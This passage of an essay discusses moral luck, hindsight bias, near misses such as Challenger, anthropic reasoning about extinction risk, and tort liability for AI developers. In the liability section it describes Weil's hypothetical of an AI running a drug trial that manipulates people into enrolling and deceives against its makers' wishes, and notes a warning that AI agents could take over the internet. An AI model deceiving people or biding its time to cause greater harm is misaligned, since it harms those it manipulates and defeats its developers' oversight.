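By contrast, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, at first found that the outcome affected punishment almost entirely through perceived negligence. They used an older story about a man named Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs and kills a stranger in his daughter's bedroom. The stranger is either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend. The 300 participants, most of them British, gave Garmess two points more punishment on an 11-point scale for killing the boyfriend. They also judged him more careless in that version, although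 his actions were the same in both.

The researchers suspected that these endings were too alike, because killing a burglar is also bad. In a second experiment with 241 people, they compared the death of the innocent visitor with an ending in which the burglar ran away unhurt and the police caught him later. This time the outcome had a strong direct effect on punishment, while the differences in blame and wrongness still came mainly from perceived negligence.

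The second result deserves more weight because other studies agree with it. Nobes and colleagues describe earlier work in which a driver steers through a pile of leaves that hides either sticks or two children. When she ran over sticks, 3% of participants wanted her jailed, compared with 80% when she ran over the children. One reason for caution is that the researchers dropped 29 people from the second Garmess experiment because their answers suggested they had misunderstood or were not paying attention. One, for example, wanted someone jailed for more than ten years for shouting at a burglar, who then ran off unhurt. Excluding people who would severely punish harmless conduct makes outcomes look slightly more important.

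Nobes and colleagues also report that people usually assign heavy punishment only when the person was negligent and the outcome was bad. This resembles Tiffany's proposal that harm increases what a person deserves only if they are responsible for it. But Tiffany was writing about blame, and the experiments find the pattern mainly in punishment.

### What is left of the intuition

Misjudged probability plausibly accounts for a large part, and perhaps most, of the extra blame people think the unlucky deserve. The statistical analyses suggest it accounts for nearly all of it, but the experiments with the expert suggest less. When the expert stated the probability, the outcome's effect on blame fell by almost half in the flood story and by about a quarter in the driving story. These reductions probably understate the role of misjudged probability, because some hindsight bias may have remained.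 In the flood story, more than half of the participants still put the chance of a flood above the 5% they had just read.

People who deny resultant luck can use this to explain why the opposite view seems attractive. In real life we rarely see both outcomes, so we often feel that the unlucky person ran a bigger risk. We can easily mistake this feeling for a belief that luck itself matters.

A small effect on blame remains even when people are told the probability, and a minority still blame the unlucky person more after comparing the two cases. This minority may be showing outcome bias, or they may accept resultant luck on reflection. We can't tell which, because the researchers did not ask them to defend their answers.

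The remaining effect on punishment is large. When Kneer and Skoczeń had participants compare the cases side by side, only about half gave the lucky and the unlucky person the same punishment. They and Machery argue that this creates no puzzle about moral responsibility, because punishment has other purposes, such as deterrence. But they asked how much punishment the person deserves, and participants who answered "more" for the unlucky toymaker may well have believed that this person deserved more. Participants may also have used punishment to express that a person who has killed three children owes something that the lucky toymaker does not. The experiments did not offer apology or compensation as separate answers, so they cannot show whether participants were judging what someone deserved or what they owed the victims.

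Experiments cannot settle what people deserve, because a majority can be wrong. The results matter most to arguments that start from the intuition that the unlucky driver is obviously worse than the lucky one. They matter much less to Talbert's argument from the nature of resentment or Tiffany's from the wrongness of causing harm, since neither depends on how many people agree.

Readers can try the comparison on the two test directors. Those who still blame the unlucky one more may want to check whether they privately doubt the 1%, since many people did not believe the expert's 5%.

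## When an outcome is evidence about the risk that was taken

The example of the two directors stipulates a risk of 1%, but in real cases we can't be sure what the risk was. If we don't know how carefully somebody worked, an accident is a reason to suspect carelessness, and a panel that refuses to consider it is ignoring evidence. Even people who think blame depends only on the ex ante risk have to find out what that risk was.

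### A careful tester and a careless one

Suppose a tester was either careful, with a 1% chance of harming somebody, or careless, with a 20% chance. We have no idea which, so we start with even odds. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then tells us what to make of the result:

odds of carelessness afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of this result if careless ÷ chance of this result if careful)

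If the test harms somebody, the odds that the tester was careless become 1 × (0.20 ÷ 0.01) = 20 to 1, so the probability rises from 50% to about 95%. If nobody is harmed, the odds become 1 × (0.80 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.81 to 1, and the probability falls only to about 45%.

In a hypothetical group of 200 testers who each run one test, half are careless. On average, the careless testers cause 20 of the group's 21 accidents, but they also run 80 of the 179 tests that go well. A single success is therefore weak evidence of care, because careless testers usually avoid accidents too.

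A run of successes says more, provided that the tester's habits stay the same and each test is a separate gamble:

| Successful tests in a row | Probability that the tester is careless |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 1% |

It takes about fourteen successes to offset the evidence from one accident. When disasters are rarer, a record of successes is almost useless as evidence. If careless testers cause harm 1% of the time and careful ones 0.01%, the probability that a tester is careless drops to 5% only after about 300 successes in a row.

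The starting odds also matter. If only one tester in twenty is careless, the same accident raises the probability of carelessness to 51%, which is hardly enough to condemn anyone. A panel that doesn't know how common carelessness is in the field can't tell from an accident how likely it is that the tester was careless.

### Whether hindsight bias is always a bias

Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that what psychologists call hindsight bias is often rational, for two separate reasons.

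One reason an outcome can be evidence about the risk is that we seldom know everything the people on the spot knew. An employee who has worked on a railway for years has seen things that no briefing for a jury can convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so if a train derailed, the employee's unrecorded observations probably pointed towards a derailment.

The other reason applies even when we have all the evidence but are unsure what it supports. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who cannot remember how to write one step of the formula. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. The analyst thinks the two versions are equally likely to be right, then learns that an exposed person got the cancer. The data haven't changed, but the analyst should now be almost sure that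 they supported the 99.9% figure.

Committee members are not perfect reasoners, so an outcome may help them judge what the evidence supported. A perfect reasoner would arguably know this already and have nothing to learn from the outcome, but Hedden doubts it, since even someone who has made no mistake should allow for the possibility of one.

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has replied that psychologists often recognise both of Hedden's points, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them, and that there is therefore still ample evidence of real bias. He and Hedden thus disagree less about what is rational than about whether the experiments showed that people were irrational.

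How much an outcome should change an estimate of the risk varies from one experiment to another. If someone's best guess at a probability is *m*, with a standard deviation of *s* (a measure of how uncertain the guess is), then learning that the event happened should raise the guess by *s*² ÷ *m*. Among the insolvency professionals whom Strohmaier and colleagues tested, knowing about the bankruptcy raised the average estimate from 48% to 52%. A shift of that size would be correct for people whose guesses had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so it does not by itself show an error.

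The experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń are harder for Hedden to explain. When they described both possible endings before saying which had happened, the difference in perceived probability disappeared. Describing an ending that did not happen adds no information about the river or the road, so it should not have removed the difference if people had been drawing a sound inference from the harm. Hedden could answer that the exercise makes people overcorrect, and he does warn that trying to remove the bias may make judgments worse. But he also concedes that people can shift their estimates too far, or for bad reasons such as protecting their self-esteem. His argument shows that it is legitimate to change an estimate somewhat after learning the outcome, but not that people usually change it by the right amount.

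*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends the defence to people's memories of their own forecasts. If you are unsure what you used to think and you generally trust your judgment, then learning that something happened is a reason to believe that you half expected it. One reader objected that the probability you assigned at the time cannot change afterwards. That is true, but your estimate of it can change, just as your estimate of a dead man's height can.

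Even a rational revision of this kind makes late testimony less useful. Hans Bethe's statements about igniting the atmosphere became firmer over the decades. He may have had good reasons for that, but his later confidence is still weak evidence of how confident he was in July 1945.

### Why the unlucky seem worse

If harm is often a sign of carelessness or malice, that might explain why moral luck seems real. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* (Levy, 2015) develops this idea using the example of two equally reckless drunk drivers, only one of whom hits a child.

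Levy argues that blame evolved to protect cooperation, so it had to target people who were likely to betray the group again. Intentions were the best guide to who would do so, but people have good reason to hide bad intentions and pass off deliberate harm as an accident. Our ancestors therefore came to treat harm as a sign of the person's intentions. On this account, people have only one theory of blame, based on states of mind, and they use harm as a rough guide to them.

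A standard objection to explanations of this type is that if the feeling came from ignorance about the drivers, it should vanish once a philosopher stipulates that they were equally careless, and for many people it doesn't. People also have the feeling when they judge themselves, though they hardly need an accident as evidence of what they intended. Levy replies that the mental process is automatic and unaffected by what we know, much as an optical illusion persists after we measure it. He concludes that we should ignore the feeling whenever we have better evidence about the person's state of mind.

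Levy's evolutionary story is speculative, as he admits, and it conveniently assumes a process that ignores all contrary information. It also fits poorly with Kneer and Machery's finding that most people blame the lucky and the unlucky equally once they see both cases. Levy could reply that these people still feel the difference but overrule it. His practical conclusion holds even if the evolutionary story is wrong, because we should rely on a direct record of what someone knew and did over a rough sign of carelessness.

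However, he has not refuted resultant luck. Tiffany's argument that causing harm makes an act more wrongful does not depend on harm being a sign of anything, so explaining where the intuition comes from does not refute the argument.

### When a court should hear about the outcome

Courts face the same choice when they decide what a jury may know. Maggie Wittlin's article *Hindsight Evidence*, in the *Columbia Law Review*, begins with the American case *Sherrod v. Berry*. A police officer looking for a robber ordered two men in a car to raise their hands, and they obeyed only after he repeated the order. The driver then reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. The officer said the driver had moved quickly, as if reaching for a weapon. Other witnesses disputed that account, and the driver turned out to be unarmed.

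The jury heard that the driver was unarmed and awarded his family more than $1.6 million. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial, reasoning that jurors should not know more than the officer did when he fired. Wittlin agrees with the dissenting judges that the evidence was relevant. There was no independent record of how the driver moved, and a man with no gun is less likely to move as if he were drawing one. The fact that the driver was unarmed was therefore evidence about what the officer saw and whether to believe the officer.

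Her test is to compare how likely the outcome would be under each side's version of the facts. The more these likelihoods differ, the stronger the evidence. The type of harm can matter more than its severity. A patient may die of a heart attack after excellent surgery, but surgeons hardly ever leave a sponge inside a patient without negligence. The size of a loss can also matter. An adviser who promised a safe investment and lost 2% of the money may have been unlucky, but a loss of 99% suggests something worse than bad luck.

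US federal judges may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Wittlin would exclude an outcome when the case is close, the outcome proves little, and jurors are likely to change their verdict out of bias. Otherwise, she wants courts to admit outcomes more often, with the lawyers describing how the same decision might have ended differently. She sees little danger that this will make jurors ignore the outcome's real value, because Bayes's rule requires asking how probable each ending was. Her view seems more convincing than Hedden's worry about correcting for hindsight at all.

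### Where the inference fails

An outcome gives us no information about a risk we already know. In another of Wittlin's examples, a father who manages his children's money bets half of it on black at roulette. The chance of losing was 52.6% whether he won or lost, so the result is no evidence about whether the bet was prudent. The same holds, less exactly, when good records survive. The weather briefing for Castle Bravo records which winds the commanders had heard about, and the fallout on Rongelap adds nothing to our knowledge of what they had heard. We know less about what the bomb's designers checked, so a yield more than twice the forecast is some evidence against them. But the lithium measurements they could have looked up are much better evidence, and once a panel has those, the size of the explosion adds little.

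The inference from outcome to fault also fails when the fault has no connection with the harm. Wittlin notes that some rules protect people's autonomy rather than their safety. A patient's survival for decades after a plutonium injection is no evidence that the doctor asked permission.

A panel can also easily count the same accident twice. Panels usually meet because something went wrong, so a member who starts by assuming that testers under investigation are probably careless has already taken the accident into account. In the worked example, counting the accident once gives odds of 20 to 1, while counting it twice gives 400 to 1 with no additional evidence. The same error can occur with an expert's estimate, because someone who reconstructs the risk after a disaster may have raised the figure because of it. A panel that then treats the disaster as a further reason for suspicion counts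 it again.

Wittlin's remedy is to start with how common carelessness is among everyone who does this kind of work, then adjust only once for the harm. Some legal scholars, including Richard Posner, would have jurors start every civil case at even odds. As Wittlin points out, this makes little sense if the aim is to find out what happened, though it seems fairer to both sides.

### Lucky escapes

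Treating every test without casualties as a success loses information, because some of those tests nearly caused harm. Suppose a careless tester has a 20% chance of causing harm, a 40% chance of a narrow escape and a 40% chance of an uneventful test, while a careful tester has chances of 1%, 5% and 94%. If a panel initially thinks the tester is equally likely to be careless or careful, an uneventful test should lower its probability of carelessness to 30%, and a narrow escape should raise it to 89%. A panel that knows only that nobody was hurt would put the probability at 45% in both cases.

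People tend to treat a near miss as a success rather than a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but rated the manager whose mission failed differently. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so it is hard to defend their choices as ordinary learning from experience.

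*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) reports studies of hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* describes this as a contrast between "resilient" escapes, which people credit to their own precautions, and "vulnerable" ones, which they put down to luck. People can也 interpret the same event in both ways. After the Green Run, Herbert Parker called the risk negligible, but his safety staff did not want a repeat.

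The best-known case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how engineers had found damaged O-rings after several earlier flights. The design did not allow for any such damage, but each time the engineers analysed it, they concluded that there was still a margin of safety and accepted the damage as normal. Each safe return then seemed to confirm their analysis. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

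The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying in such cold weather. The coldest previous launch, at 53°F, had produced some of the worst leakage. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Many people concluded that the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to schedule. Vaughan argued that they had mostly followed their own rules, and that the warnings looked far clearer after the disaster than they had when they arrived one at a time among many other problems.

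Her account is a good defence against the charge of cynical recklessness, but a weaker one against negligence. The 24 shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster all returned safely, but they were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Someone who began by thinking these two figures equally likely, and then watched 24 successful flights, should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance of being right, and a higher one after learning of the damaged O-rings.

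The habit continued after *Challenger*. Hayadan's *What your company can learn from NASA tragedies* reports that the same kind of foam loss that doomed *Columbia* in 2003 had happened on at least seven earlier launches, and that luck had prevented disaster each time. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen argue in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* that small failures like these, which cause no immediate harm and often go unremarked, are much more common than the dramatic escapes people usually think of.

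### Risks that would leave nobody to judge

A panel can correct its view of how risky shuttle flights were because some shuttles failed and people were left to investigate. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to hold an inquiry. Anyone who looks back on a risk of human extinction will find that humanity survived, however large the risk was.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom explored this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that observers survive if it does. Among the possible histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

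PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. Survivors who judged the danger from their own history would greatly underestimate it. If nobody can survive the catastrophe, Q is zero and no survivor will find one in the record, whatever P is. On this view, we can't infer from our survival how large such a risk was.

The main objection is that survival is itself evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner before a firing squad whose marksmen all miss. It would be absurd for the prisoner to dismiss his survival because he could not have observed the alternative. He has excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, a safe history is more likely if the risk was small, so finding ourselves in one should lower our estimate of the risk. The formula correctly describes what survivors will see, but there is a dispute over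 whether they should take their survival for granted or count it as evidence. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, by Teruji Thomas, argues that the survivors' record is not biased in the way the theory claims.

A defender can reply that the prisoner already existed when the marksmen fired, whereas if an asteroid had sterilised the Earth a billion years ago, humans would never have existed. That reply may work for the distant past, but it doesn't help with Trinity, because the people of 1945, like the prisoner, already existed when the risk was taken. Suppose one of them had thought it equally likely that the bomb was certain to ignite the air and that it could not. If his survival were no evidence either way, he would still have to give an identical test the next day a 50% chance of disaster, which is very hard to accept.

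So the objection succeeds for Trinity, but it gives little reassurance about smaller risks. For the outsider who put the chance of a serious mistake in the calculation at 0.1%, and the chance of ignition given such a mistake at 1%, a safe test lowers the chance of a mistake only to 0.099%. Even the more than 500 atmospheric nuclear explosions to date would not by themselves rule out a small risk. If each had carried a separate three-in-a-million chance of ending the world, humanity would still have had a 99.85% chance of surviving. The reason to believe that ignition was impossible is the physics of how hot air loses energy.

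Survival is even weaker evidence of how well the physicists did their work, because a team that had never made the calculation would have survived too. Later judges also cannot compare the results of careful and careless teams, as they might with shuttle managers, because a failure would have left no one to record it. They have to rely on what people wrote before the test, which for Trinity is mostly missing.

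## How the law separates fault from outcome

Courts also judge risk-takers after the event, often with poor records, but judges have to decide separately whether the defendant was careless and who pays for the injuries, two questions that moral critics tend to merge. A court may find that a careless person owes nothing or that a careful one must pay for everything.

### How much care is enough

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, the American judge Learned Hand (1947) gave the best-known test of how much care people must take to avoid negligence. On a January afternoon in 1944, six barges broke loose from a New York pier. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore twenty-one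 hours earlier and later invented a story to explain his absence.

Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

He applied this to the company that owned the barge and was claiming compensation, and made it bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

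Suppose the unlucky test director could have removed the 1% risk by evacuating the town for a day. If a court values each of the fifty injuries at $200,000, then

P × L = 0.01 × 50 × $200,000 = $100,000

Leaving people in their homes was negligent if evacuating them would have cost $40,000, but not if it would have cost $300,000, even though fifty people fell ill.

Hand offered the algebra only to clarify the idea, and such numbers are seldom available in real cases. The formula also gives a dollar the tester saves the same weight as a dollar of injury to a town that gains nothing from the test. Anyone who thinks the tester must be able to justify the risk to the townspeople may want more care than the formula requires.

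### Judging foreseeability as of the time

P has to be the probability the director could have known before firing. Peters (1999) explains in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* that jurors in negligence cases are supposed to put themselves in the defendant's position at the time of the act. A juror who decides from the accident that the risk must have been 20% will put P × L at $2 million and think the director obviously had a duty to pay $300,000 for the evacuation. If the planning committee's estimates were sound, the Duluth jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment made much the same mistake.

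Peters describes *Davis v. Lhim*, in which a psychiatric patient fatally shot his mother as she tried to stop him firing a shotgun. A Michigan court held that she was a foreseeable victim of his psychiatrist's negligence. The only evidence of a threat to her was an emergency room note, written two years earlier, that he "keeps threatening his mother for money". Before the shooting, few psychiatrists would probably have read that note as a warning that he might kill her.

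One proposed remedy for hindsight bias is to split the trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear how badly anyone was hurt. In mock trials, defendants won more often under this arrangement. Jurors would still know that something had probably gone wrong, since people rarely sue otherwise. Peters favours testing split trials, but warns against reforms that mainly help defendants, who already benefit from jurors' distrust of claimants and from the difficulty of bringing a claim at all. These advantages might offset hindsight bias, though he admits that nobody knew whether they did.

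### Where luck enters

If the evacuation would have cost $40,000, the two directors were equally negligent. But a negligence claim normally requires an injury, so the director who was unlucky with the wind owes $10 million and the lucky one owes nothing.

Making only the unlucky director pay is less arbitrary than it looks. If a hundred directors take the same careless risk and on average one of them will owe $10 million, each faces an expected bill of $100,000, which equals the expected harm. Since none of them knows beforehand whose wind will turn, each has as much financial reason to be careful as if everyone paid for the risk itself. Someone who rejects resultant moral luck can therefore accept the rule as a way of pricing risk, without thinking any worse of the unlucky director. The rule works only if that director, or an employer or insurer, can pay the $10 million.

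Criminal law is harder to defend in this way because punishment expresses blame. Lamond's *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* describes a long dispute over whether killing someone deserves more punishment than trying to kill them or recklessly endangering their life. Some scholars would define crimes without reference to results. Andrew Simester would keep murder and attempted murder as separate offences because killing is the worse wrong, but he thinks the two offenders deserve equal punishment, other things being equal. This is close to Zimmerman's view that results affect what people are responsible for but not how much blame they deserve.

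Simester points out that criminal courts already look for a guilty state of mind at the time of the act, not the result. He argues that praise works the same way. If Jane sends Keith roses to cheer him up and the florist delivers them to the wrong house, Simester thinks she deserves as much praise as if she had succeeded. Lamond is not convinced, because there would be more to praise if she had actually cheered Keith up. The example is unlikely to persuade anyone who already holds a view on the question.

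### When a whole industry is careless

Defendants often argue that they did what everyone else in their business did. Hand dealt with this argument in an earlier case. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow. A weather station broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug heard the evening warning because the only radios aboard were the masters' own, and they did not work. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios.

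In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable for lacking working radios. He accepted that reasonable care is usually what most people in a trade do, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must make the final decision. This famous passage went further than the case required because, as Hand noted, there was no custom about radios. Some tugs had them and others did not.

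Hand's evidence was unusually free of hindsight. The masters of four other tows had taken shelter after the morning forecast, which was milder than the evening one, before anyone knew how bad the storm would be. Hand was less careful about the price of radios, which he called cheap and reliable "now", four years after the gale, although one company had already thought them worth fitting.

So compliance with the standards of the time is evidence of care, but not proof of it. This is stricter than Fricker's view, which would excuse people who could not have been expected to think beyond the routine thinking of their period. Courts can perhaps be stricter because making a tug owner pay for a barge does not condemn the owner as a bad person.

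A defendant usually does better by showing that nobody could have known of the danger, which lawyers call a state-of-knowledge or "state of the art" defence. It would have covered the exposure through milk after the Green Run, but not the decision to run Hanford without scrubbers. The designers of Castle Bravo would have struggled to use it for lithium-7, since most of the measurements they needed already existed. These comparisons are hypothetical, because governments are generally immune from such suits.

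### Paying without fault

Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which means that people have to pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. These are uncommon activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite, where flying rubble might injure someone, and keeping a pet tiger.

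Under strict liability, the court makes no finding of fault, so it doesn't have to reconstruct what the defendant should have foreseen. Peters reports that the legal scholars Russell Korobkin and Thomas Ulen recommended wider strict liability partly to avoid hindsight bias. The bias can still affect the decision about whether strict liability applies, since any activity looks more dangerous after an accident. Legislators can reduce that problem by listing in advance the activities strict liability covers.

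Strict liability also spares victims from proving what went wrong inside a company, and it makes companies consider whether to run a risk at all. Courts rarely ask whether a risk should have been run at all in negligence cases. Weil observes that after a road accident a court will ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth making or the car needed to be so large.

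Suppose no precaution costing less than $100,000 would make the test safer, and the test is worth $60,000 to the company running it. Under a negligence rule, the company runs the test and owes no damages, so the town bears an expected loss of $100,000 for the company's $60,000 gain. Under strict liability, the company would expect to pay the $100,000 itself, so it cancels the test.

Now suppose the test would also give other people $500,000 of benefits that the company can't charge them for. Cancelling it would then be a mistake, but the company would still cancel, because it would have to pay for all the harm and would receive only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan makes this objection to strict liability for AI developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a novice learns enough from it to hack a digital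 wallet. A developer who had to pay for every such misuse might withhold the teaching from all other users too.

Weil replies that if the benefits of a system exceed its risks, developers and their customers will be willing to pay for both. This is true only to the extent that customers pay for the benefits, and he concedes that they do not pay for the benefits of safety research, which competitors can use for free. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of AI's value goes to people who never pay the developer, and neither side estimates that amount.

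Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would duplicate cover and raise total insurance costs, so the people it is meant to protect could end up worse off even if it made AI safer. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide case by case whether to impose strict liability, based on what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not apply strict liability to AI financial advisers, because a market crash hits all their clients at once and nobody can insure against it. Deciding case by case seems more promising than a single rule for everything called AI.

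### The rules for AI in 2026

In the United States, according to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) describes a New York bill, in committee in January 2026, that would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the models. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports on an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for disasters if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly.

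The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would instead declare the development of the most powerful models abnormally dangerous and make developers pay for catastrophes regardless of fault. It would also rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. Both bills count a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of property damage as a catastrophe, but they differ on whether a developer who was merely careless, or not careless at all, should pay for one.

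The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier ones.

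Several provisions guard against hindsight. Courts must consider when the product went on the market, or when it left the maker's control if that was later. A product does not count as defective just because a better one has since been released. A maker also escapes liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Member states may remove this defence, but new exceptions to it must be limited to particular kinds of product and serve the public interest.

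The defence may help AI developers less than it seems to. Makers keep control of a product for as long as they can supply updates, and knowledge gained during that period counts too, so a company that runs a model on its own servers probably can't rely on what people knew at launch. It is also unclear how courts will treat a developer who knew that models sometimes misbehave unpredictably but could not have found the particular flaw. Hindsight tends to distort judgments about whether anyone could have discovered a flaw.

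The directive covers death, injury, private property and personal data, but not businesses' losses. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after twenty-five for injuries that are slow to appear. The people around Hanford did not learn of the Green Run for more than thirty-six years, so they would have missed both limits.

### Charging for catastrophes that have not happened

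All these rules depend on the defendant being able to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages. Once the harm exceeds a company's assets and insurance, the company pays nothing more for making it worse, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making AI companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. They can be compensated for their injuries, but their case also reveals that the system deceives people against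 its makers' wishes, and a more patient system of that kind might have waited for a chance to do far more damage. Weil would have the company pay for that larger risk as well.

The extra damages needed depend on how often smaller accidents give warning of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage that nobody could pay for, and a thousand smaller accidents happen for each catastrophe. Adding $10 billion to the damages in each accident would cover the whole risk. With only ten accidents per catastrophe, the added damages would have to be $1 trillion each, which no company could pay. Weil accepts that his scheme would then fail to deter the worst risks.

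*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his paper, explains that American law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that no court has based them on harm that might have happened. He thinks legislators are more likely than judges to change this. For nuclear power, Congress reduced liability instead, capping it for power plants in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than to prevent disasters.

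The proposal brings the law closer to an ex ante judgment, because a company would pay for the risk it took even if no catastrophe happened. Who pays would still depend on luck, since the maker of an equally dangerous system that never causes a small accident would pay nothing. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe just after an accident had made one easy to imagine, and might well set it too high.

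Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil agreed that this was a danger when a reader raised it. He proposed basing punitive damages on how far the measures that prevent the small harm would also prevent the large one. That is the right thing to measure, but courts would need a much better science of AI risk to measure it.

Ramakrishnan raises perhaps the most serious difficulty, which affects every kind of liability. A company that investigates a danger creates evidence that its opponents can later use in court, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason not to look. This matters more for AI than for barges, because outsiders rely heavily on developers to discover the risks. He concludes that government bodies or independent experts need to check developers' work before harm occurs. He and two co-authors had earlier called tort law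 a gap-filler until such regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that only liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that training and deploying these systems puts other people at risk.

Weil's framework would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. An insurer has to set its price before anyone is hurt, so careless developers pay more even if they are lucky. But private insurers can cover only the harms they could afford to pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions that the government could insure against the remaining disasters and charge developers according to the risk. Lucky and unlucky developers who took the same risk would then pay the same amount, if someone could estimate the probability of a disaster that has never occurred.

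## How AI developers' risk-taking may later be judged

Courts may never hear a case about the largest risks that AI developers take, but other people will judge the developers. If AI goes well, historians will write about how its makers behaved in the 2020s. If it causes a disaster, an inquiry will probably face the same questions as the committee on the radiation experiments. That committee often had to guess what officials had believed about a risk. Historians and investigators of AI will have better evidence of what developers believed, because the heads of several AI companies have said publicly how dangerous they think their own work is.

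### Public warnings by the heads of AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quote many of the older warnings in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, and Häggström supplies dates for some of them. Newest first, the record includes:

- **November 2026.** Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".
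- **September 2026.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own) could be capable of taking over the entire internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **June 2025.** Elon Musk, who had started the company xAI after years of warning about AI, said it would "most likely" be good for humanity. He added that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't.
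- **2023.** Amodei put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Both signed an open letter on the risk of extinction that May, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- **2015.** Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

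None of these developers can later claim that they never thought a catastrophe was possible. They might still say that they did not know how it would happen. Herbert Parker at Hanford did not know that radioactive iodine could reach people through milk, and that excuses him for not allowing for it. But anyone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from causes that nobody fully understands has a strong reason to look for those causes, so ignorance excuses a company only if it looked for them.

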